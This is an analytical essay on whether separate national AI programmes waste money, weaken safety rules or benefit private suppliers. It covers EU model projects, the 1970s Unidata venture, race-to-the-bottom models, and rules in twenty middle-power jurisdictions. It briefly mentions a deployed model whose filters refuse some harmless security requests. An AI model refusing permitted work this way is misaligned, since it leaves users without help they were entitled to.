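Suppose ten countries have one unit of money each, and a useful model costs four. Ten separate projects would all fail, and all ten units would be wasted. If the countries form two groups of five, each group has five units and both succeed. In the earlier argument for many attempts, every project had the same chance of success, whatever its budget. Here a project with only one unit has no chance, so adding more projects like it doesn't help.

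Whether larger groups do better depends on how much a model costs. If ten countries each have one unit to spend and a model costs one unit, they produce ten models by acting alone, but only two if they form two groups that each fund one project. If a model costs six units, two groups of five both fail, and only a group of all ten succeeds. The cost may also rise during the work, as it in effect did for South Korea's teams, whose target depended on the world's leading models.

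Thresholds are seldom this sharp. A developer with half the money usually ends up with a weaker model, which may still be good enough to power a museum guide. But a chatbot slightly worse than ChatGPT may attract hardly anyone, because people can switch for free. Testing has a threshold too. The British institute has warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's abilities. Ten poorly funded evaluation bodies might therefore all miss the same danger and wrongly reassure each other.

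If separate national efforts are too small to reach the frontier, countries could end up more dependent on foreign suppliers, but the world could be slightly safer because each additional frontier developer adds some risk of a serious accident.

### What the frontier costs

Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. Costs may be rising more slowly than that. Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars at 2023 prices, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. All such estimates are uncertain.

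But a developer that wants to stay at the frontier pays for much more than one training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of its released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and other research. OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on research compute in 2028, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Investor.bg's *Какво се крие зад финансите на OpenAI и Anthropic преди предстоящите IPO-та*. That is 18 times the projected cost of that year's leading training run.

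Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Part of that paid for answering customers' requests rather than for development. For scale, the table compares the total with four public budgets. Amalia is a Portuguese language model that the government launched in July 2026, and OpenEuroLLM is a European consortium. The $500 million data centre is Tan and colleagues' example of a public investment too small to compete with the leading companies.

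| Public programme | Budget | Share of a $2.8 billion training run | How long it would cover Anthropic's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amalia | €5.5 million ($6.3 million) | 0.2% | About an hour and a half |
| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million (about $43 million) | 1.5% | Under ten hours |
| A new public data centre | $500 million | 18% | Under five days |
| South Korea's frontier programme | $3.5 billion | 125% | About a month |

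The European budgets are somewhat larger than they look, because both projects also use public supercomputers. In December 2025 OpenEuroLLM received more than 10 million chip-hours on four of them (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). The whole Apertus project used about the same amount of computing time, which would have cost at most $100 million commercially. Even with this included, OpenEuroLLM's budget is about 5% of the price of the projected 2027 run.

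By pooling their money, six countries with $500 million each could pay for a $2.8 billion training run, and fourteen could pay for the $6.6 billion run projected for a year later. The EU has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, so Europe as a whole has enough money for a single run. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, raises the question of whether countries will use this capacity together or in "fragmented national silos". Paying for a run every year, along with the experiments behind it, would be much harder even for a large group.

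A country that copies known methods needs less money. Epoch AI points out that the leaders spend most of their money finding out what works, so a competitor that learns this from them could match the result for a fraction of the cost. The minimum budget for matching last year's best model is therefore far lower than for matching this year's. But a country that copies has to wait for the leaders, and it will have the weaker model whenever something new and dangerous appears.

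### Europe's overlapping language models

OpenEuroLLM, which began in early 2025, aims to build open models covering all the EU's official languages. Peter Sarlin, one of its leaders, told TNW (2025) that it would unite leading European organisations in one effort instead of "many small, fragmented projects". Its 20 partners include universities, companies and supercomputing centres. Charles University in Prague coordinates it with Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory owned by the American chipmaker AMD.

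According to heise's *OpenEuroLLM aims to make AI in EU more independent and diverse*, OpenEuroLLM's total budget was €37.4 million, less than the €54 million mentioned in the tender documents, and €20.6 million of it came from the EU's digital programme. The total averages less than €2 million per partner.

It was also far from the only project. Several others with European public support cover much the same languages.

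| Project | Purpose | Public support | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | Open base models for European languages | €20.6 million from the EU, plus supercomputer time | A base model with 9 billion parameters |
| LLMs4EU | Models for energy, telecoms, tourism, public services and science | A €40 million project under the same EU programme | Due to finish in February 2028 |
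| EuroLLM | Open models for all 24 official EU languages | European supercomputers | Models with 1.7, 9 and 22 billion parameters |
| The European Commission's translation department | A model for EU institutions in the same 24 languages | The Commission's own staff and translation data | An adaptation of Mistral's Mixtral models |
| EUROPA | An open frontier model in the same 24 languages | Up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year | Chosen in June 2026 |

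Some of this is a division of labour. OpenEuroLLM is meant to build base models, and LLMs4EU, which has over 70 partners (OpenAIRE, *LLMs4Europe Launches*, 2025), is meant to adapt models for particular industries. *OpenEuroLLM* (Hajič, 2025) presents the two as parts of one programme worth about €80 million, including coordination costs. But LLMs4EU, a three-year project, started in March 2025, and OpenEuroLLM did not release its first sizeable base model until December 2026. For those 21 months, the partners in LLMs4EU had to use another base model or wait.

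The clearest overlap is between OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM. OpenEuroLLM's new model, Prelude, has 9 billion parameters and supports about 35 languages. EuroLLM had already released a model of the same size that supports 35 languages, in a version that can hold a conversation, which Prelude can't do yet. According to Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*, Prelude's developers describe it as a foundation for research, with no safety training and no tendency to refuse harmful requests. They plan to release a further-trained version within weeks.

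The two projects differ. Prelude's developers trained it on 10 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as EuroLLM used, and they publish the training data and intermediate versions of the model. Researchers can use these to study how a model acquires its abilities, which they could not do with only the finished parameters.

Merging the projects wouldn't have brought them near the frontier. Apertus, the Swiss model, took about 6.3 × 10^24 calculations to train, by a rule of thumb that gives about 5.5 × 10^23 each for Prelude and EuroLLM's largest model. Together, those two used roughly a sixth as much computation as Apertus, which was itself years behind the frontier. Duplication wastes some of Europe's money, but the projects are small mainly because each began with so little money.

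OpenEuroLLM has also reduced duplication in some ways. Its *First year progress and next steps* (2026) describes a catalogue of training data, with copies on several European supercomputers so that each team doesn't have to collect and store its own. The project also worked with EuroLLM on artificial training text for languages that have little of their own. Teams can save a lot this way without merging. Suppose ten teams each spend ten units, including six on data and software that they all need. Working separately, they spend 100 in total. If they make the common part once, they spend 46 and still have ten models.

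EUROPA is a more drastic remedy. The European Commission held a contest to build a model with more than 400 billion parameters and chose one winner, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). Concentrating the computing time is sensible if the alternative is five models that are all too small, but AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* notes that there is no fallback if the consortium fails. The earlier projects also continue, so the EU now has one more consortium building a model in the same languages.

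### Who uses the models

Tan and colleagues argue that fragmentation has already produced publicly funded models that are "not actually being used". They blame public labs' bureaucracy, fear of copyright lawsuits, and lack of commercial skills and investment. But they don't count the users of any public model. Their July 2025 figure of less than 4% of the French market is for Le Chat, an assistant made by the private company Mistral.

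That figure is weak evidence of how much people use Le Chat because it comes from Statcounter, which counts visits that chatbots send to other websites, not conversations. According to Clubic's *Chatbots IA, le baromètre de septembre*, Mistral didn't appear in Statcounter's French data in September 2026, possibly because its links hide where a visitor came from. Other measures give very different results.

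| Measure in France | Le Chat | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors, September 2025 | 1.5 million | 21.6 million |
| Share of generative AI users who use it, survey published February 2026 | 14% | 79% |
| Share of all time spent on AI assistants, April 2026 | 1% | 76% |

The visitor numbers come from Médiamétrie's *Young People at the Forefront of the Conversational AI Revolution*. Senior Actu's *les 60-69 ans ont fait un choix que leurs petits-enfants ignorent* reports the survey, in which Le Chat's share rose to 22% among users in their sixties. The researchers attributed this to older people's attachment to French products. The figures for time come from the French media regulator, according to KultureGeek's *ChatGPT est l’IA la plus utilisée par les Français*. The most likely explanation is that many French people use Le Chat occasionally but do most of their work in ChatGPT. Patriotism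 seems to encourage people to try a national product more than to rely on it.

This supports the worry about scale, because a company earns less from occasional users and learns less from them about how to improve its product. But a small developer has the least chance in consumer chatbots, and Mistral also sells to businesses and governments. Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) describes an agreement to give 10,000 civil servants Le Chat, and a goal of reaching all 5.7 million. The agreement covers less than 0.2% of them, so the size of this market depends on whether the government meets that goal.

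Popularity as a chatbot is an even weaker measure of a model like Amalia, which the Portuguese government never intended people to use directly. CNA's *Portugal launches first open-source AI model, joining Europe's sovereignty push* lists Amalia's first uses as a museum guide, decision-support tools for the navy, a lesson-planning assistant and a digital assistant for public services. A fairer test would be how many such services are still running in two years, and whether a free foreign model would have done as well.

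### Unidata and the national computer champions

European governments tried to build national champions in computing sixty years ago, when IBM dominated the market. France began in 1966, after General Electric took control of the country's leading computer maker, Machines Bull, and the United States refused to export powerful computers for the French nuclear weapons programme. The government merged several smaller firms into a new company, CII. Britain supported the merger that created ICL in 1968, and West Germany subsidised Siemens and other manufacturers.

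Each champion had to pay for its own processors, operating systems and sales network, mostly with revenue from one country, while IBM could spread these costs over the whole world. The champions' machines were also incompatible, because CII's were based on a design by the American company Scientific Data Systems, Siemens's on one by RCA, and ICL's main range on a Canadian one. Customers usually had to rewrite their programs to change supplier, so few switched, and software written for one champion's machines was of little use to the others.

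RCA left the computer business in 1971, so Siemens needed a new partner. In 1973 Siemens, CII and the Dutch company Philips formed Unidata, a joint venture to sell a single compatible range of computers, with each company making some of the models. ICL did not join. In theory, the venture would fix all three faults, since the partners would share the cost of development, stop designing competing machines and let customers move programs between models.

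The venture lasted about two years. CII was losing money and depended on the French state. One of its main shareholders, the electrical company CGE, competed with Siemens in other markets and disliked the alliance. Some people in France also feared that Siemens, which was much larger, would end up in control. In May 1975 the French government chose to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, an American-controlled company with far more customers. Siemens and Philips couldn't stop the merger, and Unidata had broken up by the end of the year.

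Philips then gave up large computers. Governments had created national champions to avoid depending on one foreign supplier, but several of those companies came to depend on another, the Japanese company Fujitsu. Siemens turned to Fujitsu for its biggest machines, and ICL later did the same for chip technology. Fujitsu bought most of ICL in 1990.

Unidata is good evidence that governments can understand fragmentation and still fail to end it. France had reasons to prefer a deal that gave CII more customers immediately, even though the deal destroyed the common project. Unidata is weaker evidence that pooling would have worked, because IBM's computer business was far larger than the three partners' combined, and the venture ended before anyone could tell whether its machines would sell. Some of the same governments supported Airbus, a joint aircraft venture that survived, at the time.

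It is also easier to switch between AI models than it was to switch between computers in 1975. People give models instructions in ordinary language, and many suppliers copy OpenAI's application programming interface (API), the set of commands through which other software uses a model. The market has therefore partly solved the problem behind Tan and colleagues' call for "one API, not twenty". Incompatibility still creates extra work elsewhere. A hospital that has trained a model on its own records usually has to repeat the training if it switches to another, and OpenEuroLLM spent part of its first year writing software to train and test models across different supercomputers. For safety, incompatible tests may matter most, because one country can't rely on another's results if it doesn't know how they compare with its own.

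### When small or separate projects are enough

Small models can serve local languages and public services well if the task is narrow and somebody is committed to using the result. The European Commission's translation department has both, along with years of carefully prepared translations. The French search engine Qwant uses Olala mini, a 7-billion-parameter model that the cloud company OVHcloud trained on European supercomputers. According to ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model*, it reportedly answers 20% faster than the model it replaced, at a third of the running cost. For such jobs, one country's budget may be enough, and pooling resources would only slow the work down. This argument fails when a country needs to match an opponent, as in cyber defence.

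Countries can also avoid the threshold by specialising. If a job that costs four units can be split into four equal parts, four countries with one unit each can complete it without a common budget. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) recommends that governments invest where they have an advantage and rely on trusted partners for the rest. This works if countries choose different specialities, make compatible parts and keep trading when they disagree. If twenty governments all choose health and their national language, they will again duplicate each other's work.

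Specialising also takes coordination within a country. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) criticises Britain for paying for computing and research without linking them to public bodies that would adopt the results. A national lab with a sensible speciality and enough money can still produce something nobody uses. Britain's procurement competition for AI startups, announced later that year, partly addresses this problem.

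Separate projects can also protect countries against a shared fault, but only if each one has enough money to succeed, because a model that is too weak to use can't replace one that fails. The projects also have to differ in substance. Prelude has its own tokenizer, but according to OpenEuroLLM its architecture closely follows that of Alibaba's Qwen3, and some of its training data comes from collections that many other developers use. Copying a published design is a good way to save money and doesn't carry over the faults in Qwen's parameters. But it makes Europe's projects less varied than their number suggests, and a flaw in the common data could affect several of them at once.

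Open-weight models lower the threshold for a useful national effort more than anything else. Singapore needed only about 6,000 chip-hours for the extra pre-training of one SEA-LION model, which almost any government could afford. Running costs are also falling. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A ministry that needs a fixed level of ability may therefore gain more from waiting a year than from joining a consortium.

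This depends on what other developers release and on what terms. Abecassis and colleagues note that the licence for Meta's Llama prohibits most military uses, so a country can't safely build its defence planning on it. According to ITPro, OVHcloud's chief executive, Octave Klaba, said that his company can't simply rely on the generosity of certain labs, and that the cost of training had fallen 20-fold in three years. Klaba sells AI services, so he has a reason to be optimistic, but if he is right and the trend continues, a model that cost $500 million to train in 2025 would cost $25 million in 2028. OpenEuroLLM's budget would cover that, while the leading run that year may cost $6.6 billion. A country that kept a small training team could then build a model about three years behind the frontier even if the releases stopped.

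## Whether national efforts lower safety standards

A country whose AI lab stays years behind the frontier still has to decide how carefully the lab works and which rules apply to it. Critics fear that competition with other countries will lead to less care and weaker rules through two races to the bottom. Developers could cut precautions because they expect less careful rivals to finish first, and governments could weaken or postpone rules to avoid slowing domestic companies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an American contest with China could cause both races.

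Developers and governments can lower safety standards independently. A government might keep strict laws while its lab rushes work that the laws don't cover, or it might relax the laws for a company that would have been careful anyway. Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without rivals, so most research on developers consists of mathematical models and games. Laws are public, though, so a race between governments to loosen them should leave a record.

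### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses an older and simpler model than Jensen and colleagues' to show what may happen when more developers join a race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu), with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

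A team that drops all its precautions gains one point, so μ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 1, dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in ability. If μ is 6, it makes up for only a sixth of the largest possible gap.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

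Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because a lab knows its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), there are two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), so it gains the difference, se, each time this extra chance comes off. The expected gain is εse/μ.
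- If it was going to win anyway, it is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en) if μ is less than en, and zero otherwise. When μ and e are both 1, two teams produce a 50% risk and five teams an 80% risk. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so each has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do if it won, while the reward for skimping on safety stays the same.

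Friendlier teams take fewer risks. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5 while μ stays at 1, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams still produce a 60% risk. A second lab in an allied country may therefore do little harm, though goodwill reduces risk less as the number of labs grows.

### When more teams make the race safer

The result can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/K, capped at 1, where K = en − e + 1. Stronger teams take more care because they expect to win. The most capable team still wins, so a disaster is likely only if the best team is weak. With more teams, the best one is less likely to be weak, just as the highest of five dice is usually higher than the highest of two.

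When μ is at least K, the risk is:

K^n ÷ ((n + 1)μ^n)

When e = 0.5 and μ = 6, K is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five, so the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Any given team takes less care when it has more rivals, because K is higher, but the better odds of a strong winner outweigh this.

| Importance of ability and enmity | What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
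|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | Only its own | 67% | 83% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | Everyone's | 67% | 83% |
| μ = 6, e = 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| μ = 6, e = 0.5 | Only its own | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| μ = 6, e = 0.5 | Everyone's | 8% | 19% |

The exception is narrow, since with e at 0.5 the formulas make five teams safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8. It also depends on secrecy, since the risk more than doubles with five teams if everyone knows everyone's capability. AI developers are somewhere between secrecy and full knowledge. They keep unreleased models to themselves, but outsiders rank each released model within days, and governments advertise the scores of their national models. Armstrong and colleagues think merging teams would usually help, and dividing them would help only in very specific situations.

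The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If a losing team can cause one too, preventing disasters becomes a weakest-link problem, and each extra team adds a danger the model omits.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models frontier labs that each choose how much of their compute to spend on making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Each lab gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Adding labs makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, the labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

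Gan also worked through an example in which three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three labs adopted the same limit on the share of compute used for capability research, this would take 69 months. If only one lab adopted the limit, the others would also slow down, but by less than under the shared limit. Gan took the 18-month assumption from someone else's scenario, so the example is a guide to the direction of the effects but not their size.

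### A laboratory far behind the frontier

All these calculations assume that a new team is a serious contender. In the 2013 model, every team draws its capability from the same range, and when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team has the same chance of winning. Portugal's Amalia and Switzerland's Apertus don't fit that assumption. Anthropic also seems very unlikely to skip a safety test because of any model that South Korea's contest has produced so far.

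The model supports this objection when every team's capability is public. The leading team then sets its safety level at Δ/e, where Δ (delta) is its lead over the second team. If e is 1, the leader's capability is 5 and the second team's is 4.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. Adding a national lab with a capability of 1 changes nothing, because only the closest rival affects the leader's choice. Adding one with a capability of 4.9 cuts the leader's safety level to 0.1.

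The objection holds for most of today's national labs, but it fails if one of them gets close to the frontier. South Korea's new frontier programme is an attempt to get there. If it works, it will affect the leading developers in a way that the country's earlier contest didn't.

A lab can also affect the leaders by helping their rivals catch up, even if it doesn't come close itself. If it releases a strong model with open weights, every company in second or third place can study and build on it. A release near the frontier could help several of these companies narrow the gap at once, though one well behind what they already have would make no difference.

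In Gan's model, if every lab published its discoveries immediately, all of them would slow to the pace they would choose together, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its own research adds. This supports openness only if the leading labs publish too. A public lab that shares its work while OpenAI and Google keep theirs secret narrows the gap between competitors without reducing the reward for winning. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals.

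A government might also provoke its rivals just by announcing that it intends to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing isn't in a country's own interest once it counts the dangers, one of which is that its rivals become more likely to race too. They criticise the idea that competing countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice for each whatever the other does. A small country's announcement would rarely frighten the United States or China, but it might well influence a neighbour of the same size.

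### An experiment with two companies

A lab that doesn't affect the leading labs may still lower its own standards while trying to catch up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in that position. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person running a company developing a technology.

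In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved the player's company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more that round, with 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival played safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end won 100 units.

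The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The chance of this was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe. For a winner who had played unsafe in every round, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of only 10% played unsafely more often than the other two groups, but the researchers added that group later.

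A further analysis looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. In the fullest analysis, a player who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe if the rival had just played unsafe than if the rival had played safe.

The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates suggest the opposite effect, with the player in front somewhat more likely to choose unsafe again. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but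 weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

The rules may also have encouraged losing players to take risks. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could expect no penalty for playing unsafe. A real lab would suffer from an accident whatever its position in the race. In another respect, the game may have made people too careful, because an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one.

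It also couldn't show what happens when more competitors enter. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game in groups of up to five. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some of the models also lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, so their choices are a poor guide to what ministers or companies would do.

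If the copying result holds outside the experiment, a national lab that publicly skips its tests to meet a deadline gives other labs a reason to do the same, even if its model is mediocre. Safe behavior may also spread, since players were more likely to play safe when their rivals had just done so.

### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

Governments face a version of this problem too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race, then restore it from a position of strength. If several countries act on this belief, each loses its safeguards and none gets the lasting lead it hoped for.

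Most of Abiri's examples are American. On taking office in 2025, President Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety, saying its requirements threatened American technological leadership. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI laws made by individual states, but the ban didn't become law. AI companies also cited foreign competition. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and warned that state laws could weaken American competitiveness and security.

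China also softened its rules, though less. A 2023 draft would have required a licence for every generative AI service before launch. The final version dropped this requirement and an unrealistic demand that outputs be accurate, but kept security assessments and strict control of political content. Abiri acknowledges that Chinese policymaking is opaque, so scholars have to infer the motive from official speeches and successive drafts.

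Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

1. A short burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow development enough to matter.
3. Being first adds more to a country's security than weak oversight takes away.

Abiri's best evidence is against the idea that a country can keep a lasting lead in AI. On a popular ranking of chatbots, the top American model's lead over the top Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, despite America's far larger supply of compute. Abiri also argues that rules do little to hold companies back, citing companies that found clear rules helpful and research that has generally found that environmental laws have only small effects on competitiveness. This is less convincing, because environmental rules seldom make a company wait before selling a product. Developers have also delayed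 or withheld some models in Britain and the EU, which suggests that rules do hold them back somewhat.

A middle power relaxes its AI laws for more modest reasons than world dominance, such as keeping a start-up in business or persuading an investor to choose Lisbon over Madrid. These reasons don't depend on a lasting lead. France, Germany and Italy had similar reasons when they campaigned to spare companies like Mistral from binding rules in the EU's AI Act. They were worried about falling further behind, so showing that leads disappear quickly wouldn't have changed their minds.

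### The rules in twenty jurisdictions

If many governments were sacrificing rules for industry, we would expect few binding duties on the companies that build AI models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed picture. It covers the EU and nineteen countries or territories without a frontier developer, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Kenya and Peru.

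Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills for four kinds of measure aimed at general-purpose AI: assessing large-scale risks, testing models and checking claims about them, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They read the original texts, recorded a measure as absent only after completing a search, and asked outside experts to check each jurisdiction. They left out defence and national security.

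They found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions, of which 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own in force, although two of them, France and Germany, are subject to EU law.

Very few of the binding provisions apply to the companies that build the models. Of 136 provisions on testing and verification, only six are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI Framework Act, require anything of developers. (The study's abstract counts only the EU's.) Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report a serious incident. Britain has twelve binding provisions, but they are all in laws about online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on developers of general-purpose models.

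These figures probably understate how much some governments can demand. None of Japan's 25 provisions was in binding law, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The study also took its categories partly from EU law, which makes the EU look more complete than it might under another scheme.

The figures fit Abiri's argument, but a simpler explanation fits them at least as well. A country without a frontier developer can't license or tax the companies whose models it has to deal with, so it regulates the organizations it can reach, such as banks, hospitals, online platforms and its own departments. Schwab and colleagues suggest that this may be a deliberate choice rather than a failure to regulate developers.

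One pattern does suggest industrial motives. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted the only measures outside the EU that would legally require developers to assess risks, test their models and report incidents. Countries with larger AI industries have mostly preferred voluntary measures. But none of the four bills has passed, and proposing a strict law is much easier than enforcing one against a company like Google. Schwab and colleagues treat the pattern as a question for further research.

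South Korea doesn't fit this pattern. It funds national champions more generously than almost any other middle power, yet it has one of the two laws that require developers to test their models. However, the law's strictest category covers only state-of-the-art models that pose a severe risk and were trained with at least 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Published estimates suggest that no developer in any of the twenty jurisdictions had reached 10^26 by 30 July 2026, when the study ended. The strictest category therefore probably contained foreign models at most, and placed no burden on South Korea's national champions.

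### Have the rules become weaker?

Showing a race to the bottom requires evidence of how rules changed and when. The study describes a single summer, and a country with few rules in July 2026 may have had even fewer in 2023.

South Korea has become stricter. It adopted its Framework Act in January 2025 and the decree that fills in the details in January 2026, and between the two it launched the contest for a national model. When Schwab and colleagues were writing, the government was consulting on further rules for the most powerful models, possibly including a duty to report incidents. The act's full title mentions both the development of AI and a foundation for trust, so helping industry was one of its stated aims, but it still increased regulation.

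Britain has also moved towards stricter rules, from a low starting point. In July 2025 its government was still unwilling to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. In April 2026, the same month the government launched its fund for domestic companies, the Crime and Policing Act added binding rules for some uses of AI. By October 2026 the government was seeking powers to inspect AI developers. The fund doesn't seem to have made ministers more reluctant to regulate, although most of the companies they wanted to inspect were foreign.

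The EU is the clearest case of a retreat because it had the strictest rules to begin with. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package it presented as a way to cut costs for businesses. The proposal would delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity, on the grounds that such codes "have limited legal effect". The EU's most detailed safety measures for frontier developers are in such a code, so they still bind only the companies that sign it. Other parts of the package strengthened supervision, for instance by having some companies report serious incidents directly to the EU's AI Office instead of to national authorities.

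Helping European business was therefore a stated reason for the whole package. This lends Abiri some support, but it doesn't show that publicly backed labs or champions were responsible for it. Banks and manufacturers also wanted simpler rules, and the duties on developers of the most capable models remained in force.

Canada comes closest to choosing industry over regulation. Its government introduced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, but the bill lapsed in January 2025. Its 2026 strategy, "AI for All", promises to expand the country's safety institute but doesn't require developers to test their systems. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues not to expect a general AI law, because the government's priority was commercialisation. The expert added that Canada's voluntary code has little effect because the major frontier developers haven't signed it. This is one anonymous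 person's explanation, and the bill itself lapsed because the parliamentary session ended.

Elsewhere, rules have stalled for other reasons. Universities and civil society groups, as well as companies, opposed Chile's bill, and the government that took office in March 2026 hasn't supported it. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

These changes don't look like a general race to the bottom. Two of the four main cases became stricter while their governments were spending heavily on domestic AI. But before 2024 hardly any country had binding rules for developers of general-purpose models, so there was little to weaken. Competition could also lower standards earlier, by discouraging governments from writing rules at all. That effect would be hard to detect, because developers would have few duties whether governments were protecting an industry, doubted that they could enforce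 rules, or hadn't got round to writing them.

It is also unclear how far one country's weak rules would spread, and Schwab and colleagues describe two views. On one view, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give full safety documents only to customers in countries that demand them. A strict country then loses few developers to a lax one and has less reason to weaken its own rules. On the other view, the EU's code requires changes to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market costs too much, so companies that sign the code apply it worldwide. If so, the code also protects people outside the EU, and weakening it would expose them to more risk too.

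South Korea may soon provide a better test. If each of the 10,000 chips in its frontier programme performs about 10^15 useful calculations a second, together they could reach 10^26 calculations in about four months. The government would then have to decide whether its strictest duties apply to a model it paid for. The definition leaves it some discretion, because officials could conclude that the model wasn't state of the art.

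## Whether private companies gain when countries act separately

South Korea wants its frontier programme to reduce its dependence on foreign AI. Yet more than four-fifths of the programme's budget will pay for Nvidia chips, so an American company gains whether or not the programme succeeds. Critics fear that separate national programmes will strengthen the companies that governments hoped to rely on less. The extreme outcome would be private-company dominance, where a few companies set the terms on which countries get and use AI.

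Those terms cover more than price. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse and set the model's filters to refuse some harmless computer security requests. Both decisions may have been sensible, but a company in San Francisco made them for users everywhere. A dominant supplier is also harder to regulate, because a regulator can't credibly threaten to suspend it if the country's hospitals would stop working without it.

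### Dependence on a company or on its government

A country that buys American AI depends on both the seller and the American government, which can give the seller orders. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, distinguishes between being locked into contracts with American firms and being locked out of their technology. A company usually wants to keep a paying customer, so if the customer loses access against the company's wishes, a government is probably responsible.

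Dependence on one company and dependence on the US government need different remedies. A ministry that dislikes OpenAI's prices can switch to Google, but switching won't help if the US government restricts both. The damage from a restriction also depends on what the country has bought.

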